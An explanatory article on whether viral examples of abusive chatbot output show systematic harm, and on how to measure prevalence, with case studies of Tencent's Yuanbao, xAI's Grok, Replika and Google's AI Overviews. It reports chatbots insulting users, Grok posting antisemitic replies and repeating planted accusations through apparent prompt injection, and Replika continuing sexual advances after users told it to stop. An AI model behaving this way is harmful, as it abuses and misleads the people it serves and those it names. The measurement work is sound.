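# Whether abusive chatbot outputs shared on social media show systematic harm, and how to measure it

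## What is in dispute when a chatbot's abusive output spreads online?

Chatbots sometimes produce text or images that insult, threaten, demean or sexualize a person or group. Only one user sees most of this abusive output, but occasionally someone posts an example that spreads widely. People then argue about what the example proves.

In January 2026 a user of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, posted screenshots and a screen recording of Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. When the user asked for help with computer code, Yuanbao told them to get lost and called one request dumb. Tencent apologized and, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

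Tencent considered this an accident, but others saw a pattern, with some grounds. The user reported two outbursts within two hours, after prompts that contained nothing prohibited or sensitive. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reported that several users had shared such screenshots, whereas The Star described only one user. In February, TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) covered a second case, in which a man in Xi'an asked for a festive New Year image, changed his prompt several times, and got an obscene insult in place of the greeting.

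Both readings could be correct. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day. If the chatbot sends ten million replies a day and one in a million is abusive, it sends ten abusive replies a day. Tencent could truthfully call that a low probability, and users would keep finding new examples while the fault lasted.

### How an output reaches the public

Most people talk to chatbots in private, so an abusive reply becomes public only if the user shares it, usually as a screenshot. A screenshot may leave out earlier messages, including many polite replies, and anyone with an image editor can alter it. In the Yuanbao case, some Chinese users suspected that a human had typed the insults. Tencent said its system logs contained no evidence of that, but nobody outside the company could check.

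People can also share a chatbot's output through a link that opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own website. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone who has a link from a personal account can open it, the creator can limit it to a single response, and later messages appear only if the creator updates the link. Because the company hosts the page, a link is better evidence than a screenshot that the chatbot produced the words, but it is not much better evidence of what led up to them, since it may show only one response.

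Shared chatbot conversations have sometimes leaked in bulk. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that Reddit users had found a search phrase that listed many shared Claude conversations on Google. One contained explicit material that Anthropic's policy forbids. In an earlier leak involving xAI's chatbot, Grok, the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* put the number of indexed conversations at nearly 300,000. Even a collection that large may not represent what chatbots usually do, because it contains only conversations that somebody thought worth sharing, and people may share strange ones more often than dull ones.

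Grok's output can also become public without anyone deciding to share it. On the social network X, a user can call on Grok in the middle of a thread, and its answer immediately appears there as a public post. The person it concerns may be reading the same thread. In March 2026, users were asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about football clubs. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters sickening, says government* reports that some of the resulting posts falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died.

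Abuse in Grok's public replies is easier to measure because the harmless replies are public too. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, set up ten accounts that opened Grok's page of replies at random times of day and saved the most recent exchanges, about twenty per visit. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they gathered 2,039,067 conversations. A collection of screenshots can't provide a comparable sample because people rarely post screenshots of harmless replies. The method doesn't cover private chats with Grok, however.

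### Why the same prompt can bring different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The pick is usually a likely token but occasionally an unlikely one. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next step, so a reply that happens to begin rudely is more likely to continue rudely. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but chatbots for the general public normally run with some of it.

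If someone types the prompt from a screenshot into the same chatbot and gets a polite answer, that is very weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. If a prompt produces an insult once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no insult.

A chatbot's replies are drawn at random from probabilities that people have shaped, mostly through training before release. The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. It can set the tone (formal, playful, blunt) and rule out subjects. Because the same instructions go into many conversations, one badly chosen line can change replies to many unrelated users.

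Safety filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the user's request before the model answers, or the reply before the user sees it, and block what they recognize as harmful. They also make mistakes. When an abusive reply reaches a user, the model has produced it and any filter in place has failed to block it, so both may need repair.

What the user wrote can also be in dispute. *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, reports that Lancaster University researchers found ChatGPT can mirror a user's abuse and escalate to insults and explicit threats if the hostility goes on long enough. The Yuanbao user, by contrast, reported making only ordinary coding requests, while the people who prompted Grok about football explicitly asked for vulgarity.

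A user who asks a chatbot to mock their own poetry seems to have no complaint when it does. The user's request is a much weaker defense when the abuse targets other people. Liverpool and Manchester United complained about the football posts, and neither club had asked Grok for anything. Such requests had also become a trend by then, so xAI could have expected more of them.

### Systematic and isolated failures

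To call a failure systematic, researchers would need to show that abusive outputs recur in foreseeable use because of a shared cause, such as an instruction, a training change or a missing safeguard. An isolated failure is an abusive output that has no known shared cause and seldom recurs under the same conditions. Some cases fit neither description yet because the abuse has recurred for unknown reasons.

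Neither definition specifies how often abuse must occur. If a faulty line in a system prompt made a chatbot insult anyone who mentioned one small town, it might affect only one reply in ten million. The abuse would still be systematic, because it would happen whenever someone mentioned the town and stop once the line was deleted. A widely used chatbot could also produce a thousand abusive replies in a week with no common cause. Measuring how often abuse happens requires a count, while finding out why it happens requires something closer to an experiment, such as running the same prompts with and without a suspect instruction.

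A third question is how severe the abuse is, which can't be determined from its frequency or cause. A rude remark to a programmer and a threat to somebody in despair each count as one incident, but a company might reasonably tolerate the first at a rate that would be unacceptable for the second.

Tencent's statement combined these questions. "Low-probability" describes frequency, although the company gave no figure in the coverage. "Anomaly" suggests that there was no ongoing cause. By apologizing for a "bad experience", Tencent treated the harm as slight, which is probably fair for a few rude remarks about code. In February, the company was a little more specific and attributed the insult to abnormal outputs in multi-turn interactions, meaning conversations with several rounds of request and reply. That identifies a condition but not the cause. If repeated corrections do make an insult more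 likely, the failure looks systematic, because users very commonly correct a chatbot several times.

"Systemic risk" is a separate, legal term in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It refers to society-wide risks that come from very large services, so a systematic failure in a small company's chatbot would not count as one.

### A share of what?

Prevalence is the share of a stated total that is abusive in a stated period. For a chatbot, that total, the denominator, might be all replies, conversations or users, or all the views that the replies received. Most of the confusion over "how often" comes from people using different denominators without saying so.

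A hypothetical chatbot posts in public and produces 100 abusive replies in a week. Some of the replies are in the same conversation, and some users see several. A few spread widely, bringing the total for all 100 to half a million views.

| Denominator | Total for the week | Abusive part | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 80 | 0.04% |
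| Users | 50,000 | 40 | 0.08% |
| Views | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 5% |

All four rates are correct, although the highest is 500 times the lowest. The company will probably prefer the first and its critics the last. An engineer who wants to know how reliably the model behaves needs the rate per reply, while someone asking how many people encounter abuse needs the rate per user. The rate per user also tends to rise with the length of the period, since a person who uses the chatbot for a year has more chances to be insulted than one who uses it for a day.

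View counts measure exposure, and a single post can account for most of the views. In January 2024, a London musician posted screenshots of a chat in which the delivery company DPD's customer service bot swore and disparaged the company. The post had 1.3 million views when Time magazine reported on it. All of those views were of one conversation, so they largely reflect what people enjoy reading and don't measure how often the bot swore.

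The same is true of real data. After Grok's image tool caused an outcry at the start of the year, Fontana and colleagues looked for non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), AI-made sexualized pictures of real people produced or shared without their consent. They confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for such a picture and Grok supplied it, though they could not verify consent case by case. These made up 3.05% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyze, but about 0.07% of all 2.04 million conversations in the collection, most of which involved no image from Grok. The cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who requested images.

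Even the 4.2% figure doesn't show how unevenly the requests were spread, with nine users accounting for about a fifth of the cases. "User" here means the person who asked for the picture. The people in the pictures are a different group, and a percentage of Grok's users doesn't measure how many of them there were.

### The vocabulary of counting

Nobody can read two million conversations, so researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each output as abusive or not. They call the classifier an LLM judge when it is a language model following written instructions. Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5 as an LLM judge for the first pass through their image conversations.

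A classifier's precision is the share of the outputs it flags that are truly abusive, and its recall is the share of the truly abusive outputs that it flags. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, so its precision was about 58%. The researchers' estimate would have been over 70% higher if they had published the raw count of flags. Qwen3.5's recall was about 98% on a sample of 200 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand. But half of those conversations were ones it had already flagged, which can make recall look higher than it is across the whole collection.

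The remaining term is the confidence interval, which shows how far chance in sampling could have moved an estimate. It is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If a researcher draws 10,000 replies at random and finds 10 abusive ones, the estimated prevalence is 0.1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. A larger sample would narrow it. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it does not correct for a classifier that mislabels replies or for abusive posts deleted before the count began. It also assumes that the researcher drew the replies at random, and screenshots of Yuanbao posted on RedNote are not a random sample.

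## What can a viral example prove, and what can it not?

One authentic example proves that a chatbot could produce that output as its company was running it that day. This is enough to refute a company's claim that its chatbot can't produce such output. The example doesn't show how often the chatbot does so, who receives such replies, or what people have to type to get them.

How a chatbot was prompted can completely change what an example shows. In August 2026, Grok posted on X the baseless claim that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, watched child sexual abuse material, and it also called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), the words came from users' own profiles, which users had found they could ask Grok to repeat. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026),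 a Ukrainian summary of the original report by the technology site Futurism, adds that Grok, when asked for an explanation, attributed the posts to "prompt injection" and said there was no evidence for the claim.

Prompt injection means tricking a model into following instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Grok's explanation is weak evidence that this happened, because a chatbot's account of its own mistake is just another generated reply. If users openly asked Grok to repeat their profiles, it was following an ordinary request.

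Either way, the posts prove that Grok would publish a false accusation of a serious crime, and a call to kill a named man, when a stranger supplied the words. They give no reason to think that Grok would have come up with either by itself. Someone who saw only a screenshot of Grok's post couldn't have known that a stranger had supplied the words, because the screenshot didn't include the profile text.

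### What happens before a reader sees an example

Selection bias is error that arises because some examples are more likely to be seen than others. With chatbots, it enters at several points and doesn't always skew the evidence in the same direction.

Some users set out to get a bad reply. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a popular challenge among users of Replika, a virtual friend or partner app. People gave their Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do, and some reported that it acted out killing animals or people. Examples like these make abuse look more common than it is for people who just want to talk. But people who test a chatbot this way look only for the failures they think of, so a fault that appears after an ordinary request could go unnoticed for longer.

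The user then decides whether to post the reply. Since people seldom post dull replies, abusive ones probably make up a much larger share of posts than of everything chatbots write. But most people who get an abusive reply presumably close the window and tell nobody, so the number of authentic public examples is only a minimum count of abusive replies. People may be especially reluctant to post the worst ones, such as replies that sexually harass them or encourage them to hurt themselves, because they have good reasons to keep those conversations private.

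Other people's reactions determine which posts spread. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues analyzed 563,312 Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. Jason Burton and colleagues applied the same model to other collections of posts in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021) and got inconsistent results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If outrage does help a post spread, a chatbot's threat will spread further than its clumsy joke, and the public will think abusive replies are nastier than they typically are.

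News coverage can also make one incident look like several. Three days after its first article on the Musk posts, IBTimes UK retold the story in *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (David, 2026). Someone who read both articles, plus Futurism's and InternetUA's, would have seen four accounts of the same few days of posts.

Deletion has the opposite effect because it removes examples before anyone can count them. After Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, many of its posts disappeared, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

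Some viral examples are fake, and the fakes are hard to weed out. In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries at the top of search results, to everyone in the United States, and screenshots of bad answers soon spread across social media. Quartz included an answer suggesting suicide to a depressed user in its list of viral cases. But in *AI Overviews*, its reply at the end of that month, Google stated that faked screenshots had implied dangerous results on topics including depression, and that those overviews never appeared.

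As with Tencent, only Google's own logs could settle the question. Google encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves, but repeating a search is as poor a test as repeating a prompt. Google was also correcting bad overviews at the time, which could change the result.

### What ten viral posts are compatible with

Suppose that a chatbot sends a billion replies in a month and ten abusive ones go viral. The expected number of viral posts is the number of replies, multiplied by the share that are abusive, multiplied by the chance that an abusive reply goes viral. Very different combinations give the same answer:

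| Share of replies that are abusive | Abusive replies in the month | Chance that one goes viral | Expected viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The bottom row requires one in ten abusive replies to go viral, which may seem high, but a busier chatbot would need a much smaller share. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a rate of one in ten million would produce around 7,500 abusive replies in a month, and the public would see ten examples if one in 750 of them went viral.

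Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form starts with the odds a person gave one hypothesis against another before seeing the evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If someone thinks the top and bottom rows of the table are equally likely, seeing ten viral posts shouldn't change their view, because the expected number of posts is ten in both rows and so the ratio is one.

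The result changes a lot if they know the chance of going viral. Suppose each abusive reply has a one in 1,000 chance, independently of the others. They would then expect ten viral posts if the abuse rate is one in 100,000, and one if it is one in a million. The probability of seeing exactly ten is about 12.5% at the higher rate and about one in ten million at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio is over a million to one in favor of the higher rate.

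Ten viral posts would be strong evidence if anyone knew how likely an abusive reply was to go viral. Nobody outside the company knows this, and the company may not either. Viral posts are also not independent, because when one spreads, other users look for more abusive replies.

Comparing a chatbot with itself over time avoids part of the problem, since the chance of an output going viral may stay roughly constant from one week to the next, even if nobody knows what that chance is. On a Friday in July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI had improved Grok significantly, and by the following Tuesday Grok was calling itself MechaHitler. When a new kind of abuse appears within days of an update, it is reasonable to suspect the update. But this comparison is still imperfect, because Musk had also invited people to look for changes. NPR reported that he told them they "should notice a difference" when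 they asked Grok questions.

### How drug regulators use reports like these

Drug regulators have had this problem for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects through schemes such as Britain's Yellow Card or the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. The FDA therefore warns against using its reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs among people who take a drug.

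Regulators use the reports to find signals, which are possible problems that deserve investigation. One method is to compare reports about one drug with reports about others. If liver failure appears in 20 of 400 reports about a new drug, or 5%, but in only 1% of reports about all other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is five, which is high enough to prompt an investigation. Investigators then turn to better data, such as medical records that include patients who had no reaction. The ratio can mislead because doctors report a side effect more often once they have read about it in the news.

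The same calculation would work for complaints about chatbots. If 5% of the complaints about one chatbot mentioned threats, against 1% for its competitors, its developers should investigate. But the higher share wouldn't prove that the chatbot threatened people more often, because it might have few other faults to complain about.

AI incident databases also collect reports, but counts of their entries are even harder to interpret than counts of drug reports, which usually concern one patient each. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is one entry covering around 3 million images that Grok produced in twelve days. The Lancaster University study of ChatGPT, in which researchers provoked the abuse themselves, also has one OECD entry, so a count of entries would give the two equal weight.

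The OECD's entries also come from news articles, so they depend on what journalists chose to cover. If the number of entries doubled in a year, the cause could be more abuse, more people using chatbots, or more reporters covering them. The database is still a good place to find out what has gone wrong somewhere, if readers follow the links. The OECD marks its summary of the Grok case as AI-generated, so the linked articles are the better source.

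### Studies of what users shared

Researchers who can't see private conversations have learned a lot from the ones people share, but more about what kinds of abuse occur than about how often abuse occurs.

Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of posts from Replika's main forum on Reddit, ending in March 2023. They used software to extract the text from users' screenshots, yielding 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behavior by Replika in 454 of them, or 22.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the rest. In total, the team identified 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29.3%.

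These are percentages of what users chose to post. Replika had more than 10 million users, so only about one in 1,000 contributed an excerpt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those who did may differ from the rest. It isn't entirely clear whether this makes the percentages too high or too low, since users of an enthusiasts' forum post sweet and funny moments as well as alarming ones.

The study also defines "harmful" broadly, counting factual mistakes, such as calling the French Open a golf tournament, and changing the subject when a user is upset. Verbal abuse accounts for 658 entries, or 1.9% of all excerpts, and sexual misconduct for 1,678, or 4.7%. GPT-4o may also have labeled too many excerpts harmful. If the researchers' hand-coded sample is a fair guide, the true share by their standards is between about 21% and 24.5%, well below 29.3%.

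Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for complaints about the same app in Google Play Store reviews. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept those that a program classed as negative, which left 35,105. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to search these for complaints of sexual harassment, defined as unwelcome sexual behavior that made the user feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. The model flagged 1,040 reviews. The researchers read them all and rejected 240, leaving 800.

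Those 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of everything collected, but neither figure measures the share of users Replika harassed. Many users never write a review, and the researchers point out that complaints over-represent bad experiences. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some cases. They excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens to save money, and a detailed account of harassment could easily be longer. They also left unread the tens of thousands of reviews that GPT-3.5 didn't flag.

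The two studies are more convincing together than separately, because the habits of one Reddit forum can't explain complaints in an app store. In both, people complained that Replika continued its sexual advances after they had told it to stop, and 177 of the 800 reviews described persistent behavior of this kind. This is good evidence that the behavior recurred among many users over a long period, though it doesn't show how common the behavior was.

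In 2025, the Washington Post analyzed a broader collection of ChatGPT conversations. beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for* quotes the newspaper's explanation that users had made the chats public by creating share links and the Internet Archive had later preserved them. The Post downloaded 93,268 conversations and analyzed the roughly 47,000 that were mainly in English. People sorted a random 500 of them by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points.

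That margin covers only the error from using 500 chats to represent the 47,000. The 47,000 may not represent ChatGPT use in general. The Post found that users were discussing their emotions in about 10% of the chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a representative sample from inside OpenAI, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the categories differ and a chat isn't the same unit as a message. But an estimate of abusive replies based on shared links would have the same problem, and the error could be larger, because an abusive reply is itself a reason to share.

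### Google's one in seven million

When screenshots of AI Overviews went viral in 2024, Google said that some were fake and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which an overview appeared. It also argued that many of the genuine errors came from questions people seldom ask. For example, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. One of the few web pages on the subject was a satirical piece republished by a geological software company, and the overview repeated it.

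The rate is reasonable evidence that Google's summaries were not routinely obscene or dangerous, but it is little help in judging how often they were wrong. Google counted overviews that were "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", and it described the advice to put glue on pizza only as unhelpful, so the count may have left out many of the famous mistakes.

A rate per unique query also differs from a rate per search. If a million people type the same question and get the same harmful answer, that presumably counts as one unique query. And Google reported only the violations it had found. It mentioned monitoring feedback and outside reports but didn't say whether anyone had checked a random sample of overviews. If Google mostly waited for complaints, its rate would be affected by under-reporting, as a drug regulator's files are.

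Later researchers measured accuracy using questions they had chosen before they saw the answers. The Decoder reported on a test that the startup Oumi ran for The New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't support rose from 37% to 56%. The 50% figure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) apparently reflects these unsupported answers, which is why it is much higher than the 9% error rate from the same project.

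Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" and that most of the examples were searches people wouldn't do. The complaint is partly fair, because SimpleQA consists of questions chosen for being difficult for language models, so a 9% error rate on them doesn't imply a 9% error rate on everyday searches. Popular Science's *Study* nevertheless applied a failure rate of about one in ten to Google's five trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. That estimate also assumes that every search produces an overview. The comparison between October and February is more reliable, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

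Google's objection doesn't apply to *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. It compared the overviews with featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page. The two were inconsistent in 33% of cases where both appeared. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards. In 2024 Google defended AI Overviews by saying they were about as accurate as featured snippets, but that isn't very reassuring if the snippets have similar gaps. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) takes the same approach to health questions in general, using 3,611 questions and grading criteria that physicians wrote for each.

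None of these researchers repeated Google's own count, so they neither confirmed nor refuted its figure of one in 7 million, which could be accurate. An answer can be wrong or leave out a medical warning without breaking a content policy, and the later tests suggest that such answers are far more common than policy violations.

### When one example is enough

A company doesn't need to know how often a severe failure happens before acting on it. If an authentic conversation shows a chatbot encouraging even one person to kill themselves, the developers should find out why. Fixing the cause often takes little effort relative to the harm. For example, xAI could stop Grok from repeating accusations planted in users' profiles even without knowing how many people had planted them.

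Google's response to embarrassing answers in 2024 supports the view that a viral example can reveal a fault without showing how often it occurs. Google described the queries behind those answers as rare, but it still studied the examples for patterns and made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and ordinary users' posts in answers where they could mislead. Few people ask how many rocks to eat, but a system that mistakes satire for fact will get other questions wrong too.

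Users have also found problems that a company hadn't disclosed. In February 2025, people on X discovered that an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly blocked it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. Nobody was abused in that case, but users traced a strange pattern of answers to a specific instruction. Replika abruptly shut down erotic roleplay in early 2023 after users protested about unwanted advances, then restored it for some users a month later. The company may already have known about the problem from its own data, in which case it was the public complaints that made it act.

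The rate of abuse matters more when the remedy has serious downsides. Withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people rely on might be right if it abuses one user in a hundred but excessive if it abuses one in ten million, at least when the abuse is limited to insults. A regulator can't tell from ten screenshots which of these cases it is dealing with.

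## How often does Grok post abusive replies on X?

The only published estimate from a broad sample is that about one in 1,100 of Grok's replies is abusive. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 public threads containing Grok's replies from March to early October 2025. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of the replies, or 0.09%. It labeled none as an identity attack, its category for hatred aimed at a group, even though the period includes July 8, when Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks that became world news.

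### Sampling replies without a full list

X doesn't publish a list of everything Grok has posted, so outsiders have to search for its replies, usually through an API, a service that lets a program request posts in bulk. Each search returns a limited number of results, far fewer than Grok posts. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that it averaged 13,088 replies an hour between August and November 2025. Researchers therefore have to choose which periods to search and how many replies to take from each.

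For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) ran searches at one-minute intervals from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and found 452,045 posts, or just under four a minute. Searches this frequent are unlikely to miss even a brief episode of abuse entirely. But if each search returns about four posts however many Grok wrote, a reply from a busy minute is less likely to be sampled than one from a quiet minute. The sample would then under-represent abuse that comes in bursts, such as when users copy each other's requests.

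Bobek and colleagues then kept only exchanges for which they could retrieve both the user's prompt and Grok's reply. This requirement and some smaller exclusions left 169,137 pairs. If a user deleted an embarrassing request, Grok's answer dropped out of the data too.

Migliarini and colleagues instead set a quota for each six-hour block of the day. They took up to 300 conversations per block in most months, but only about 150 in July and the first week of August, while they were adjusting their software. They started from a Grok reply and followed the thread upward to recover the earlier posts.

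A fixed quota also over-represents quiet periods. The daily cycle makes little difference, since the busiest six-hour block had only about 1.4 times as many requests as the quietest, judging by the hourly counts Mei and colleagues recorded in August 2025. Changes over months matter more. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reported that users called on Grok 2.3 million times in one week of June 2025, while Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million calls in the last week of August. With the same quota in both weeks, a reply from June would be about three times as likely to be selected as one from August.

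The quota also favors threads in which Grok posts repeatedly, because the search can find a thread through any of Grok's replies. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor busy or controversial discussions. This probably raises the measured rate of abuse, since people are more likely to swear at each other and at Grok in a heated argument.

It is also unclear when in each six-hour block the conversations were posted, because Migliarini and colleagues don't explain how they spread their searches over the block. At the volume Mei and colleagues measured, Grok writes 300 replies in less than two minutes, so if the search tool listed the newest posts first, a block's whole quota could have come from its last few minutes.

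Mei and colleagues' own sample avoids some of these problems. They collected 500 English-language exchanges a day, spread across the hours in proportion to the previous week's traffic, and retrieved each one just after Grok posted. Forty-eight hours later, 15% of the replies were gone. In most of the cases they checked by hand, the user's prompt was gone too, so moderators may not have removed most of the missing replies.

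Measuring how often Grok posts abuse requires a sample, because abuse has no predictable wording to search for. Fact-checking requests are easier to collect in full, because people tend to use stock phrases such as "is this true?" Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compiled what they describe as an exhaustive set of 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity.

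### The 366 flagged replies

Migliarini and colleagues used Detoxify, a free classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 on several kinds of toxicity. They used one version for English and another for six other languages. A reply had to score above 0.90 for general toxicity before it could receive a more specific label, and each flagged reply received only one label.

| Label | Replies |
|---|---|
| Obscene | 150 |
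| General toxicity | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 0 |
| Threat | 0 |
| Identity attack | 0 |
| **Total** | **366** |

If 366 replies are 0.09% of the total, the collection held roughly 400,000 Grok replies, a little over two per thread. If the replies were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08% to 0.10%. Sampling error in the overall rate is therefore minor compared with the error from missing posts and classifier mistakes.

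Three annotators read all the flagged replies to see what had led to them. They found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted, and that the cases mostly followed two patterns.

In the first, a user asked Grok to adopt a persona. For example, Grok complied when someone asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok treated the style as an instruction to follow, even though it would normally avoid such language.

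In the second, Grok mirrored a hostile user's tone. The user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and called it a slur. Grok explained the effect of heat on muscle proteins, swearing repeatedly as it did so. xAI later described something similar in its account of the July episode. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, the company said an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of users had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

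The paper doesn't report how many of the 366 replies fit each pattern. It also doesn't show how often a persona or a hostile message leads to toxicity, because the annotators didn't review cases where Grok stayed polite.

Data from Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok usually stays polite when responding to harassing prompts. The researchers used a language model to sort users' prompts by purpose, and it classed 0.4% as harassment, more than four times the share of replies that Detoxify flagged. Even if every flagged reply answered a harassing prompt, Grok would have avoided toxic language in more than three-quarters of its replies to such prompts. This comparison is rough because the two samples cover different periods, and the model probably put rude prompts that mainly asked for information in another category.

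The examples also show that a toxic reply isn't always abusive. The Nepal translation was crude, but it expressed sympathy and insulted nobody. The boiling-water answer was coarse but fairly friendly. But in another flagged reply, Grok called a user a "dipshit" while explaining why a page had vanished from a US Defense Department website. The paper doesn't report how many of the 366 replies insulted or demeaned someone, so the number of abusive replies could be well below 366.

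### Why the July episode is missing

According to the xAI statement reported in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, and remained active for about 16 hours. In one reply quoted by CBS News, Grok accused a woman of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, then said of her surname, "every damn time". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that multiple users shared replies containing the same phrase. Grok clearly attacked people for their identity during the study period, so the count of zero needs explaining.

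#### Deleted posts

Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises when some outputs disappear before anyone counts them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI was already "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" by early evening Pacific time on July 8.

X didn't remove all the offensive posts at once. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reported that one offensive reply was still live at publication. Blue Square Alliance, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, wrote that X deleted many of the posts after they had begun to spread widely. If moderators found posts mainly because people were sharing them, less visible ones may have survived. There could be many, since half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after two days.

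Migliarini and colleagues recovered every message in about 89.7% of their threads, but the share of threads affected by deletion could be more than the remaining tenth. They found threads by searching for Grok's replies. If X had already deleted the only Grok reply in a thread, the search would have missed that thread, and it wouldn't be counted as incomplete.

Their dataset records how many posts are missing from each thread. Researchers could check whether threads from July 8 are missing more posts than threads from a week earlier. A large difference would support the deletion explanation, though a small one wouldn't rule it out.

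#### A small sample

Even without deletions, the sample might have contained few antisemitic replies. At about 150 conversations per six-hour block, a 16-hour episode yields about 400 conversations. Suppose that Grok posted 200,000 replies in that time, close to the average that Mei and colleagues later measured, and that each conversation contributes one randomly chosen reply. The table shows how many antisemitic replies the sample would contain at several assumed rates of such replies. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from the *@GROKSET* paper.

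| Assumed share that were antisemitic | Antisemitic replies in 16 hours | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 10,000 | 20 | Almost zero |

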